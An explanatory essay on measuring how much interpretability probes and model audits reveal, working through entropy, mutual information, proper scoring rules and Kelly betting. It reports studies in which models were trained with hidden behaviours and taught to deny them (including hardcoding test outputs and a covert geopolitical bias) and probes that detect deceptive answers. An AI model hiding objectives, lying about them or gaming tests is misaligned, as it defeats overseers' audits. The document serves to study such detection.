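# How to Quantify the Information an Interpretability Probe or Audit Provides About a Model

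## What probes and audits are, and what it means to learn from one

A large language model is a neural network that passes text through a stack of layers to predict the next fragment of text. At each layer, the intermediate state of the computation is a long list of numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers study these numbers to learn things about a model that may not be clear from its outputs alone. A *probe* is a small predictor trained to detect a property from the activations, such as whether the answer the model is giving is a lie. An *audit* is an investigation of a whole model, with or without access to its activations, to determine whether it has a given trait, such as a hidden objective.

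Probes and audits both produce evidence, some of it more informative than the rest. Quantifying that evidence means stating how far a result should change an observer's probabilities, and in what units. Researchers usually report a probe's accuracy or an audit's success rate, but neither figure measures this change by itself. If 95% of a model's answers are honest, a probe that outputs "honest" every time is 95% accurate, yet an observer learns nothing from its output.

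### One probe and one audit

Probes began as a way of studying how models represent language. The idea, as Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes it, is to train a classifier to predict some linguistic property from a model's representations. The commonest kind is linear. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write it as

$$\hat{y} = g(W h_\ell + b)$$

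where $h_\ell$ is the vector of activations at layer $\ell$, $W$ and $b$ are the numbers that training adjusts, and $g$ turns the raw score into a prediction. Training minimises the prediction error on labelled examples. The model itself stays as it was.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained linear probes to detect deception in Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model. They fed simple factual statements to the model as if they were its own responses. Each statement was used twice with the same wording ("The blue whale is the..."), once under an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once under an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. They dropped the last five tokens (word fragments) of each response so that the probe could not rely on whether the statement was true. They then trained a logistic regression on the layer-20 activations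 to distinguish the two instructions.

The test used ten other datasets of responses that the model had generated itself. It measured AUC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly picked deceptive response above a randomly picked honest one; random scoring gives 0.5. With the default pair of instructions, the mean AUC was 0.689, but results varied widely between datasets. The probe reached 0.984 on a dataset in which the prompt openly tells the model to lie, but only 0.374, worse than chance, on one that puts the model under pressure to contradict facts it knows. An observer who knew that the ranking runs backwards on that second dataset could reverse it and get 0.626, so the scores do carry some information there, though they mislead anyone who reads a higher score as a sign of deception.

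*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides an example of an audit. It uses 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as constant flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and each trained not to admit to its behaviour. An investigator agent, also a language model, chats with the target model, uses any extra tool the experimenters provide, and then makes ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. A run succeeds if a judge model finds the true behaviour among the ten guesses. The experimenters ran the agent 16 times for each combination of model and tool. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool, which has an auxiliary model write many opening passages for the target model to continue outside the chat format.

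These success rates work well enough for comparing tools. They are less useful to an auditor who has ten guesses about a new model and no answer key. The guesses don't come with probabilities, so the auditor can't work out from the success rate how strongly to believe any one of them.

### Properties of an input and properties of a model

The two examples differ in what is unknown. In the first, the unknown is a property of an input or a response, such as whether an answer is deceptive. Researchers can collect thousands of labelled answers, and each is a new case. In the second, the unknown is a property of the model, such as whether it has a secret loyalty or whether its developer trained it on toxic text. Each model is then one case, however many prompts it answers. For each tool, AuditBench has 896 runs of the agent but only 56 models. The 16 runs on each model show how reliable the agent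 is on that model, but together they still count as one case.

People often confuse these two unknowns because the data look alike in both cases, with rows of labeled activations or transcripts. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) set up an audit where the distinction matters. They trained one model on toxic internet comments and another on non-toxic ones. For each comment in a test set, they picked one of the two models at random, had it continue the text, and described its processing with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into separate, more readable features. The observer had to judge from these signals whether the model was the one trained on toxic comments.

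This gives as many rows as test comments, but only two models, so the experiment can measure only how well the features distinguish those two. If the models also differed in sentence length through some accident of training, a signal that tracked sentence length would do very well in the test but be worthless for judging a third model. A general claim about models trained on toxic text needs a sample of models, which is hard to obtain.

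Some questions, such as whether a model is lying, can be answered from the transcript in some cases but not others. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, assembled 163,016 transcripts with labels for whether the model states something it believes to be false. The transcript nearly always determines the label, because the statement contradicts either something earlier in the transcript, such as a tool's output, or a fact that any competent model can be presumed to know. Researchers can reuse such labels across models. The same team also tested cases where the transcript does not determine the label. They took two models that each denied having a certain hidden goal. Only one had the goal, so the same denial was a lie from that model and honest from the other. Their probe separated the two sets of activations with an AUC of 99.5%.

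The question is whether a particular denial is false, but the answer depends on a fact about the model, and the comparison includes only two models. It is still better evidence than a test that fits its predictions to those same two models would be, because the team trained the probe on the other transcripts and so could not have fitted it to quirks that distinguish this pair. Such a quirk could still match the probe's score by chance, and one pair of models is not enough to rule that out.

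### Target, result, prior and posterior

Call the unknown the *target*, $X$, with possible values $x_1, \dots, x_n$. The *result*, $Y$, is what the observer gets to see: a probe's score, a flag, an auditor's report. The *prior* $P(x_i)$ is the probability that the observer gives to each value of the target before seeing the result, and the *posterior* $P(x_i \mid y)$ is the probability afterwards. Bayes' rule connects them:

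$$P(x_i \mid y) = \frac{P(x_i)\,P(y \mid x_i)}{\sum_k P(x_k)\,P(y \mid x_k)}$$

Suppose a probe flags 80% of deceptive answers and 20% of honest ones. If half of all answers are deceptive, a flag raises the probability of deception from 0.5 to 0.8, and the absence of a flag lowers it to 0.2. If only one answer in a hundred is deceptive, a flag from the same probe raises the probability from 1% to about 4%. How much an observer learns therefore depends on both the probe and the observer's prior.

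### Entropy, mutual information and Kullback-Leibler divergence

*Entropy* measures how unsettled a set of probabilities is:

$$H(X) = -\sum_i P(x_i)\log_2 P(x_i)$$

Even odds on a yes-or-no target have an entropy of 1 bit; probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 have 0.72 bits; certainty has none.

*Mutual information* is the expected drop in the entropy of the target once the result is known:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - \sum_j P(y_j)\,H(X \mid y_j) = \sum_{i,j} P(x_i, y_j)\log_2\frac{P(x_i, y_j)}{P(x_i)P(y_j)}$$

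If the prior odds are even, the made-up probe reduces entropy from 1 bit to 0.72 bits whether or not the flag appears, so the mutual information is 0.28 bits.

*Kullback-Leibler divergence* applies to a single result, and measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior:

$$D(P_y \,\|\, P) = \sum_i P(x_i \mid y)\log_2\frac{P(x_i \mid y)}{P(x_i)}$$

If an audit raises the probability of a hidden objective from 0.2 to 0.8, the divergence is $0.8\log_2 4 + 0.2\log_2\tfrac{1}{4} = 1.6 - 0.4 = 1.2$ bits.

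Entropy has not dropped here, since 0.2 against 0.8 is as uncertain as 0.8 against 0.2, but the auditor now favors the opposite hypothesis. For a single result, then, the drop in entropy can be zero even when the divergence is not. Roche and Shogenji show in *Information and Inaccuracy* that the two are equal when averaged over all possible results, and that this average is the mutual information. They also derive the same quantity as an expected reduction in inaccuracy.

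The amount of information also depends on what counts as the result. In AuditBench, the result could be the full record of the agent's conversations and tool outputs, or just the ten guesses. If the guesses depend on the hidden behaviour only through the record, then by the data-processing inequality they cannot have more mutual information with the behaviour than the record has. In practice, they can have much less. One model cheated on programming problems by hardcoding the expected test outputs. A sparse-autoencoder tool found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent still asked generic coding questions and missed the behaviour.

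### Scoring rules and strict propriety

Information theory is one way to quantify what an observer learns. Another is to treat the observer's probabilities as forecasts and measure how wrong they are. Philosophers treat this as a kind of decision theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) lays out a framework in which states of belief take the place of actions, and each has a value that depends on how the world is. A *scoring rule* $S(Q, i)$ supplies such a value by measuring the inaccuracy of the forecast $Q$ when $x_i$ is true, so lower scores are better.

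A scoring rule is *strictly proper* if a forecaster's own probabilities, and no others, minimise the inaccuracy that the forecaster expects. In symbols, for all $P$ and $Q$,

$$\sum_i P(x_i)\,S(P,i) \;\le\; \sum_i P(x_i)\,S(Q,i)$$

with equality only when $Q = P$. Suppose a forecaster believes that an answer is deceptive with probability 0.8. The table gives the inaccuracy that this forecaster should expect from announcing 0.8, and from exaggerating and announcing 1.

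| Score | Inaccuracy of a forecast | Announce 0.8 | Announce 1 | Strictly proper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | $-\log_2$ of the probability given to the truth | 0.72 | infinite | yes |
| Brier (one-term) | (outcome − probability)² | 0.16 | 0.20 | yes |
| Zero-one | 0 if the side given more than 0.5 is true, otherwise 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | no |
| Linear | 1 − the probability given to the truth | 0.32 | 0.20 | no |

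The first entry, 0.72, is also the entropy of the forecast. Entropy is the logarithmic inaccuracy that a set of probabilities expects of itself.

The linear score fails, although it looks like the most natural of the four, because announcing a probability other than the one you believe can lower your expected inaccuracy. In Roche and Shogenji's example, someone who believes 0.8 expects an inaccuracy of $0.8(1-0.8) + 0.2(1-0.2) = 0.32$ from announcing 0.8, but only $0.8(1-1) + 0.2(1-0) = 0.2$ from announcing 1. In general, someone who believes $p$ and announces $q$ expects an inaccuracy of $p + q(1-2p)$. This is a straight line in $q$, and for any $p$ above one half it slopes down all the way to $q = 1$. Under the Brier score, the expected inaccuracy is a curve whose lowest point is at $q = p$.

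The usual argument for strictly proper scoring rules is that they reward honest forecasts. For probes and audits, a second argument from Roche and Shogenji probably matters more: a rule that is not strictly proper can make a forecast look less accurate after learning. For example, an auditor might be 95% sure that a model has no hidden objective, then drop to 80% after a worrying result. Under the auditor's new probabilities, the old forecast has an expected linear inaccuracy of 0.23 and the new one 0.32, so the linear score rates the update as making the forecast worse. The Brier score rates it as an improvement, with expected inaccuracy falling from 0.18 to 0.16.

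The zero-one score, which is one minus accuracy, lies in between. It is proper in the weak sense that an honest forecast never worsens the expected score, but all forecasts on the same side of one half earn the same score. Guo and colleagues use this score for their toxic-comments audit. By this measure, the worried auditor has learned nothing, because 95% and 80% lead to the same verdict.

### Information present and information used

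All of these quantities describe what an observer outside the model can learn, not how the network later uses its activations. Mutual information is also symmetric ($I(X;Y) = I(Y;X)$), so it cannot distinguish cause from effect. A probe may find a property in the activations that plays no part in producing the output.

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports experiments on synthetic data in which probes recovered a property well above chance even when it was random noise with respect to the network's task. The networks had encoded it incidentally. Smaller networks encoded less of it and did the main task about as well. It is also unsafe to infer from a probe's failure that the information is absent, because the probe may simply be too weak to extract it.

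To find out whether a model uses the information, researchers have to intervene. Barez and colleagues describe two ways of doing so. Amnesic probing removes from the activations the component along the probe's direction $w$,

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\,w$$

and then checks whether the model's behaviour changes. If performance drops, the information that the edit removed was contributing to it, provided that the edit did not damage other concepts along the way. If performance holds up, little follows, since the model may carry the same information elsewhere. Activation patching goes the other way. It takes the component from a run in which the property is present, inserts it into a run in which the property is absent, and checks whether the output shifts accordingly.

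Barez and colleagues list evaluating alignment or safety from probing results as an inappropriate use of probes. That seems too strict for monitoring. A probe that detects only a correlate of deception can still flag deceptive answers, as long as the correlation holds where the probe is used. But if the model doesn't use the feature it detects, the correlation could break down on new kinds of text or after further training, without any drop in the model's performance to reveal the change.

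## Information as an expected reduction in inaccuracy

One way to quantify the information in a probe's output or an auditor's finding is by how much it is expected to improve the accuracy of an observer's forecast. Under the logarithmic score, this expected improvement is the mutual information. Other scores give other measures, each suited to a different use of the forecast.

### The recipe

The calculation starts from a prior over the target and the probability of each result given each value of the target. It has five steps.

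1. Choose a scoring rule $S$.
2. Compute the inaccuracy that the observer expects of the prior, $H_S(P) = \sum_i P(x_i)\,S(P,i)$.
3. For every possible result $y_j$, work out the posterior $P_{y_j}$ and compute its expected inaccuracy $H_S(P_{y_j})$ in the same way, with the posterior probabilities as weights.
4. Average the posterior figures, giving each result the weight $P(y_j)$.
5. Subtract the average from the prior figure.

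The difference is the expected inaccuracy reduction:

$$R_S(X;Y) = H_S(P) - \sum_j P(y_j)\,H_S(P_{y_j})$$

Under the logarithmic score, $S(P,i) = -\log_2 P(x_i)$, so $H_S$ is the entropy and $R_S$ is the mutual information $I(X;Y)$.

For the Brier score and a yes-or-no target, let $p$ be the probability of "yes". The squared error is $(1-p)^2$ if the answer is yes and $p^2$ if it is no, so the expected inaccuracy is

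$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

This is the variance of a variable that equals 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the recipe therefore gives the expected fall in variance. (Many authors, Roche and Shogenji among them, add up the squared errors on both answers, which doubles every Brier figure for a yes-or-no target.)

Under the zero-one score, the observer expects to be wrong with probability $1 - \max_i P(x_i)$. The recipe then gives

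$$\sum_j P(y_j)\max_i P(x_i \mid y_j) \;-\; \max_i P(x_i)$$

which is how much more often the observer's best guess will be right with the result than without it.

Some plausible inaccuracy scores cannot measure information. Roche and Shogenji consider the reciprocal of the probability given to the truth, which falls as the forecast improves. But each possible value contributes $P(x_i) \times 1/P(x_i) = 1$ to the expected inaccuracy, so the total is the number of possible values whatever the forecast, and every experiment provides zero information by this measure.

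### One result under three scores

The earlier probe flags 80% of deceptive answers and 20% of honest ones, and the prior odds are even. Either result leaves the observer with a probability of 0.8 for one hypothesis and 0.2 for the other, so we don't need to average over the results.

| Score | Expected inaccuracy before | Expected inaccuracy after | Reduction | Share of the largest possible reduction |
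|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 1 | 0.722 | 0.278 bits | 28% |
| Brier (one-term) | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 36% |
| Zero-one | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 60% |

The three reductions are in different units, so their sizes can't be compared directly. Dividing each by the reduction that a perfect probe would achieve removes the units, but the resulting fractions still differ. The probe achieves 60% of the possible reduction in guessing error but only 28% of the possible reduction in entropy. Because the fraction of available information a probe recovers depends on the score, readers can't interpret that fraction without knowing which score was used.

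### What a single result is worth

These averages help a researcher choose between probes or plan an audit, but a finished audit has only one result. Roche and Shogenji show that the fall in expected inaccuracy, $H_S(P) - H_S(P_y)$, can misstate the value of that result, though it seems a natural measure. In their example, there are five hypotheses, which could be five candidate hidden objectives for a model. The leading hypothesis has a probability of 0.6 and the other four have 0.1 each. A result then leaves all five at 0.2. Entropy rises from 1.77 to 2.32 bits, so the result appears to have contributed −0.55 bits, even though the auditor has learned something useful from it, that the leading hypothesis was no better than the others.

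The mistake is using 1.77 bits, which is the inaccuracy the auditor expected of the old forecast before seeing the result. After the result, the auditor should judge both forecasts by the new probabilities. The old forecast has an inaccuracy of 0.74 bits if the former favorite is true and 3.32 bits if one of the other four is, so its expected inaccuracy is now $0.2 \times 0.74 + 0.8 \times 3.32 = 2.80$ bits. The new forecast's inaccuracy is 2.32 bits whichever hypothesis is true. The result has therefore improved the auditor's forecast by about 0.48 bits.

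In general, the value of a single result is

$$v_S(y) = \sum_i P(x_i \mid y)\,\big[S(P,i) - S(P_y,i)\big]$$

For the logarithmic score, $v_S(y)$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from prior to posterior. If the score is proper, $v_S(y)$ can't be negative, and if it is strictly proper, $v_S(y)$ is zero only when the result leaves the probabilities unchanged. With the linear score, $v_S(y)$ can be negative. For a yes-or-no target, however, its average over results is twice the Brier score's average, so the problem appears only when the linear score is used on a single result.

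A practical argument also supports judging the old forecast by the new probabilities. In *Changes in Utility as Information*, DeGroot argues that a decision-maker should neither regret nor throw away an observation that leaves more uncertainty than before. He compares the best decision given the observation with the decision the person would have made without it. The observation's value is the difference between their expected utilities, both computed from the posterior, and it is never negative.

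The fall in entropy and the improvement over the old forecast can rank results quite differently. The table applies both measures to three results that Roche and Shogenji discuss, all starting from the probabilities 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1.

| New probabilities | Fall in entropy (bits) | Improvement over the old forecast (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Favorite up to 0.9, the others down to 0.025 | 1.10 | 0.33 |
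| All five at 0.2 | −0.55 | 0.48 |
| Favorite and one rival trade places | 0 | 1.29 |

A result that confirms the hypothesis an auditor already favored is the most informative when measured by the fall in entropy, but the least informative when measured by the improvement over the auditor's earlier forecast. Without the result, the auditor would still have held nearly the right view.

The two calculations agree on average, as the previous section noted. Suppose a test either raises the favorite to 0.9 or sets all five probabilities to 0.2. The posteriors must average to the prior, so these results have probabilities of 4/7 and 3/7. The expected fall in entropy is then $\tfrac{4}{7}(1.10) - \tfrac{3}{7}(0.55) = 0.39$ bits, and the expected improvement is $\tfrac{4}{7}(0.33) + \tfrac{3}{7}(0.48) = 0.39$ bits. An auditor deciding whether to run the test can therefore use either calculation,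 but one reporting what the test found should use the improvement over the old forecast.

The choice of measure also matters for estimation. In *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, Frankel and Kamenica (2019) consider a researcher who has a sample of posteriors from people who started with the same prior and wants to estimate the average value of the information source. Averaging either the reductions in uncertainty or the improvements gives an unbiased estimate, but in a small sample the average reduction can be negative, even though the true value never is.

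The improvement of 0.48 bits is only what the auditor expects. If the old favorite was the true hypothesis, the result has raised the forecast's inaccuracy from 0.74 to 2.32 bits. An auditor who misreads a result and changes their mind drastically will also compute a large improvement. Researchers can check a probe against labelled answers to see whether inaccuracy falls, but there is usually nothing to check an audit of a new model against, so the figure is only as reliable as the auditor's updating.

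Entropy on its own is still useful after the result is in, because it measures how much uncertainty remains. *Uncertainty, Information, and Sequential Experiments* (DeGroot, 1962) studies a rule under which an experimenter continues until uncertainty has fallen to a level fixed in advance. With 2.32 bits remaining, an auditor following such a rule would keep testing if the fixed level were lower.

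### Concave measures of uncertainty

DeGroot's 1962 paper starts from uncertainty instead of inaccuracy. An uncertainty function assigns each probability distribution a non-negative number, and the information in an experiment is the expected reduction in uncertainty from prior to posterior. This has the same form as the recipe, with any uncertainty function in place of $H_S$. When the experimenter has a specific decision to make, DeGroot proposes deriving the function from the losses from the available actions.

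The uncertainty function needs to be concave so that no experiment has negative expected information. A function is concave if a straight line between any two points on its graph never rises above the graph. When an observer updates by Bayes' rule, the posteriors average out to the prior. In the 80% example, the posteriors are 0.2 and 0.8, and the prior is 0.5. The average uncertainty after the result is the height at 0.5 of the straight line joining the curve's points at 0.2 and 0.8. If the curve is concave, that height can't exceed the uncertainty of the prior.

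Every proper scoring rule produces a concave function. For any fixed forecast, the expected inaccuracy is a straight line in the observer's true probability. An observer who can choose the best forecast gets the lowest of these lines at each point, and the lower boundary of a set of straight lines is concave. The same argument holds for the expected loss from the best of a set of actions. In *Changes in Utility as Information*, DeGroot adds the converse, that every suitably regular concave function arises from some decision problem. He concludes that there is no sharp line between measures of information that depend on a decision-maker's utilities and measures that seem to depend on probabilities alone. Choosing a concave function therefore amounts to choosing a decision problem, even if nobody has written the problem down.

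The curve also shows the value of a single result, which is the vertical gap at the posterior between the curve and its tangent at the prior. The worried auditor of the previous section raised their probability of a hidden objective from 0.05 to 0.20. The tangent to the Brier curve $p(1-p)$ at 0.05 reaches a height of 0.1825 at 0.20, where the curve's height is 0.16, so the result was worth 0.0225.

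Some experiments are at least as informative as others under every concave function. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains that this condition is equivalent to the Blackwell order, in which one signal is at least as valuable as another for every decision problem. A full probe score is always at least as valuable, in this sense, as a flag computed from it by a cut-off. But the ranking applies only to averages, as an example adapted from DeGroot shows. Suppose a probe's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 3 for honest answers and from 1 to 4 for deceptive ones. Two-thirds of scores fall between 1 and 3 and are useless, while the rest settle the question. A flag that shows only whether the score is above 2 always moves the probabilities a little. With even prior odds, the full score provides 0.33 bits on average and the flag only 0.08 bits, yet two-thirds of the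 time the observer would have learned more from the flag.

DeGroot's definition excludes some quantities that could reasonably count as measures of information. Ginebra (2007), in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*, uses the same ordering of experiments to set minimal requirements for a measure of information, and finds measures that meet them but can't be written as prior uncertainty minus expected posterior uncertainty.

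### Which measures correspond to a decision

Frankel and Kamenica consider single results about a target with finitely many possible values. They call a measure of information *valid* if it equals the value of the result in some decision problem. They use DeGroot's definition of value, which is the expected gain, under the posterior, from switching to the action that is now best. They call a measure of uncertainty valid if, in some decision problem, it equals the expected utility someone would gain by learning the truth before acting instead of acting now.

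They prove that a measure of uncertainty is valid exactly when it is concave and equals zero under certainty, which they present as a restatement of a known result. A measure of information, on their main theorem, is valid exactly when it meets three conditions:

- A result that leaves the probabilities unchanged has zero information.
- No result has negative information.
- For any two signals, the expected total is the same in whichever order the observer sees them.

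Entropy reduction violates the condition on negative information. The condition on order is harder to check by eye. It applies only on average, because the only measure that satisfies it for every pair of results is the one that is zero everywhere.

Frankel and Kamenica also show how the two kinds of measure pair up. They call a measure of information and a measure of uncertainty *coupled* if, for every prior and every signal, the expected information equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Two valid measures are coupled if and only if they come from the same decision problem. In that case the information in a result is the gap between tangent and curve, which mathematicians call a Bregman divergence. In the other direction, the uncertainty of a forecast is the information that the observer would expect from learning the truth outright:

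$$H(P) = \sum_i P(x_i)\,d(x_i, P)$$

where $d(x_i,P)$ is the information in moving from $P$ to certainty that $x_i$ is true.

Kullback-Leibler divergence therefore pairs with entropy, and squared distance with variance. If a researcher measures what an audit found by squared distance and what remains unknown by entropy, the two amounts won't sum to the initial uncertainty.

Within one coupled pair, expected information is additive over successive observations. DeGroot proved this for every measure of this type and pointed out that earlier literature had wrongly treated additivity as unique to the logarithmic measure.

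### Squared distance and absolute distance

For a yes-or-no target, let $p$ be the prior probability of "yes" and $p'$ the posterior. The value of a single result under the Brier score is

$$p'(1-p)^2 + (1-p')p^2 - p'(1-p') = (p'-p)^2$$

So squared distance between prior and posterior is the measure of information that results from using the Brier score. It corresponds to the decision problem of announcing a probability and receiving a penalty equal to the squared error.

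Absolute distance, $|p'-p|$, fails the condition on order, though it looks just as reasonable and is easier to explain. Suppose an auditor starts at even odds on whether a model has a hidden objective. The auditor has two sources of evidence, a test that is right 80% of the time and the model's full training record, which settles the question.

| Measure | Test first, then record | Record first, then test |
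|---|---|---|
| Kullback-Leibler divergence | 0.278 + 0.722 = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Squared distance | 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25 | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 |
| Absolute distance | 0.30 + 0.32 = 0.62 | 0.50 + 0 = 0.50 |

The auditor ends up knowing the same thing either way, but has learned more, as measured by absolute distance, if the test came first. Frankel and Kamenica point out that if a client paid by absolute distance, an auditor who could settle the question at once would earn more by giving a partial answer first. They prove that the valid measures of information are the only ones that never give a seller a reason to delay, provided that payments can't be negative and a report that changes nothing earns nothing.

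No decision problem has absolute distance as its value of information. The same is true of any metric on probabilities, meaning any distance that is symmetric and never makes a detour shorter than the direct route. This result doesn't rule out squared distance, which isn't a metric. Going directly from 0.2 to 0.8 gives a squared distance of 0.36, while stopping at 0.5 gives 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18.

Decisions with a threshold help explain the failure. Suppose someone must choose between two actions and switches when the probability passes $r$. Frankel and Kamenica scale the payoffs so that moving from $p$ to $p'$ is worth $|p'-r|$ if the threshold lies between the two, and nothing otherwise. With a threshold at 0.5, going from 0.49 to 0.9 is worth 0.4 and going from 0.51 to 0.9 is worth zero. For the value to equal the distance from the prior, the threshold would have to equal the prior and change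 with it. But a real threshold depends on how bad each of the two mistakes is, so it doesn't change when the prior does.

Absolute distance can therefore be right at one fixed prior. In the 80% example it gives 0.30, which equals the gain in best-guess accuracy because the prior is at the zero-one score's threshold of 0.5. This assumes that an observer at even odds, who has no best guess, guesses by coin toss. But if the prior is 0.6 and the posterior 0.8, the distance is 0.2 and the gain in accuracy is zero, because the best guess stays the same.

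Thresholds also give a way to compare the valid measures. For a yes-or-no target, Frankel and Kamenica show that every decision problem is equivalent to a weighted collection of threshold problems. The zero-one score puts all the weight on 0.5. Spreading the weight evenly over all thresholds gives

$$\int_p^{p'} (p'-r)\,dr = \tfrac{1}{2}(p'-p)^2$$

so the Brier score suits somebody who is equally likely to face any threshold. Entropy corresponds to weights proportional to $1/(r(1-r))$, which grow without limit towards 0 and 1. A threshold at 1% gets about 25 times the weight of one at 50%. The logarithmic score is therefore a natural choice for people who care a great deal about the difference between unlikely and very unlikely, and a poor one for people whose decisions all turn near even odds.

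All of these measures for yes-or-no targets ignore near misses, which can matter when there are more than two possible answers. Roche and Shogenji point out that a scoring rule does not reward shifting probability from one false answer to another that is closer to the truth. If the target has a numerical scale, such as the share of toxic text in a model's training data, an auditor can start from the decision problem of estimating the number with squared error as the loss. DeGroot shows that the uncertainty is then the variance of the quantity, and the information in a result is the squared shift in the quantity's expected value.

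### The betting problem behind mutual information

The decision problem that fits mutual information is proportional betting. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagines a gambler with a private wire that transmits the outcomes of chance events, with some errors, while bookmakers are still taking bets at the original odds. The odds are fair: a dollar on outcome $x$ returns $1/P(x)$ dollars if $x$ happens. After receiving the signal $y$, the gambler divides the whole of their capital among the possible outcomes, with a fraction $a(x \mid y)$ on each, and reinvests whatever comes back. Each bet multiplies the capital by $a(x \mid y)/P(x)$, where $x$ is the outcome that occurs. Over many bets, the capital grows at a rate of

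$$G = \sum_{x,y} P(x,y)\log_2\frac{a(x \mid y)}{P(x)}$$

doublings per bet. The best policy is to bet in proportion to the posterior, $a(x \mid y) = P(x \mid y)$. Substituting this into the formula makes $G$ equal to the mutual information.

If the wire is right 80% of the time on even-money bets, the gambler puts 80% of their capital on the outcome the wire indicates and 20% on the other. Each bet multiplies their capital by 1.6 when the wire is right and by 0.4 when it is wrong, so $G = 0.8\log_2 1.6 + 0.2\log_2 0.4 = 0.278$, the same number as before. Ten bets with eight wins and two losses turn one dollar into $6.87. Always betting everything on the indicated outcome would give a higher expected capital, but the gambler would have an 89% chance of being broke after ten bets.

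The wire still adds exactly the mutual information to the growth rate when the odds are unfair, as long as the bookmaker takes no cut. If the bookmaker does take a cut, Kelly's formulas become more complicated and no longer have this simple interpretation. In general investment markets, mutual information is only an upper bound on how much a signal can add to the growth rate. *The Efficiency of Investment Information* (Erkip and Cover, 1998) reports this result and credits it to Barron and Cover.

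Other assumptions about investors lead to other formulas. Cabrales, Gossner and Serrano had earlier found that the reduction in entropy ranks information for investors who would do anything to avoid ruin. In *The Appeal of Information Transactions* (2012), they allow for ruin and derive an index that uses Kullback-Leibler divergence in the opposite direction, from posterior to prior. The two indices are close for small amounts of information and a uniform prior, but differ significantly for larger amounts.

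Kelly states that his result requires the gambler to be able to reinvest winnings and vary the amount bet on each outcome. He contrasts this with a gambler whose wife allows him to bet one dollar a week and not reinvest his winnings. That gambler should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return. At even money, this is the likelier outcome, and with the same 80% wire he makes an average profit of 60 cents a week. The wire's value to him is the 0.30 gain in accuracy multiplied by the two-dollar difference between winning and losing, a calculation that doesn't use the 0.278 bits.

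Few decisions about AI models closely resemble proportional betting. A developer who has to release a model or hold it back can't do 80% of one and 20% of the other, and the gains from one good decision don't become the stake in the next. The developer is closer to the gambler with one dollar, except that the threshold depends on how bad each mistake would be and will rarely be at even odds.

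## Whether the logarithmic score has a special claim

Mutual information is the usual measure of what a probe reveals, but the betting problem behind it is a poor model of most decisions about AI systems. Roche and Shogenji defend mutual information on other grounds. They argue that anyone who wants information to make their beliefs more accurate should, with few exceptions, measure inaccuracy by the logarithmic score, which leads to mutual information. Their argument works only if the target has at least three possible values, and it depends on a condition that other philosophers dispute.

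### Measure sensitivity

Mutual information is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence from prior to posterior. But other divergences also equal zero when a result changes nothing and are positive otherwise. An auditor could instead add up the absolute or squared differences between the old and new probabilities, then average the total over the possible results. Roche and Shogenji construct a case in which an observation provides more information about one question than about another according to mutual information, but less according to both of the other measures. They call this the problem of *measure sensitivity*. If information is only the size of a change in probabilities, no single measure gives a definitive answer.

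One solution would be to show that Kullback-Leibler divergence is the only adequate divergence. Roche and Shogenji think this is unpromising because the divergence behaves oddly for a measure of distance. Going from a probability of 0.5 to 0.8 gives 0.278 bits, but going from 0.8 back to 0.5 gives 0.322. In the earlier audit, which raised the probability of a hidden objective from 0.2 to 0.8, the hypothesis that lost probability contributed −0.4 bits to the total, even though its prior and posterior also differed.

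Further conditions rule out some candidates but leave more than one. Frankel and Kamenica's test excludes absolute distance but not squared distance. In *Equivalence of Informations Characterizes Bregman Divergences*, Chodrow (2025) proves that two ways of calculating how much a weighted collection of vectors varies always agree only for Bregman divergences. Both squared distance and Kullback-Leibler divergence belong to this class.

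### The uniqueness theorem

Roche and Shogenji propose measuring a reduction in inaccuracy instead of a distance. The −0.4 bits then make sense, because the forecast has become worse if the hypothesis that lost probability is the true one. But each scoring rule gives a different measure of inaccuracy, so they require the score to be strictly proper and *monotonic*. A score is monotonic if whichever of two forecasts gives the truth a higher probability is always the less inaccurate. Such a score depends only on the probability given to the truth and ignores how the forecast divides the rest among the false answers. Statisticians call such a score *local*.

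Only the logarithmic score meets both conditions, apart from changes of unit and added constants. Roche and Shogenji credit this theorem to Bernardo, and *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces* (2011) states it for targets with more than two possible values. McCutcheon (2019), in *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring*, traces a version of it to Shuford, Albert and Massengill half a century earlier. He also shows that their assumption of a differentiable score is unnecessary, although it allows a short proof.

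Let $s(q)$ be the inaccuracy of a forecast that gives the truth probability $q$. A forecaster with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$ chooses the announcement $q_1, \dots, q_n$ that minimises $\sum_i p_i\,s(q_i)$. At the minimum, shifting a sliver of probability from one hypothesis to another makes no difference, so $p_i\,s'(q_i)$ is the same for every $i$. Strict propriety puts the minimum at $q_i = p_i$, and therefore

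$$p_i\,s'(p_i) = p_j\,s'(p_j)$$

for every pair of hypotheses. If there are three or more hypotheses, two of the probabilities can take any values that add up to less than 1. The product $x\,s'(x)$ must then be the same for all $x$. Call it $-c$. Integrating gives $s(x) = -c\log x$ plus a constant.

If there are only two hypotheses, with probabilities $x$ and $1-x$, the condition reduces to $x\,s'(x) = (1-x)\,s'(1-x)$. Many functions satisfy this, including the one-term Brier score $s(x) = (1-x)^2$, for which both sides equal $-2x(1-x)$. With three or more hypotheses, the one-term form is no longer proper, so the Brier score has to add up the squared errors on all the hypotheses, including the false ones.

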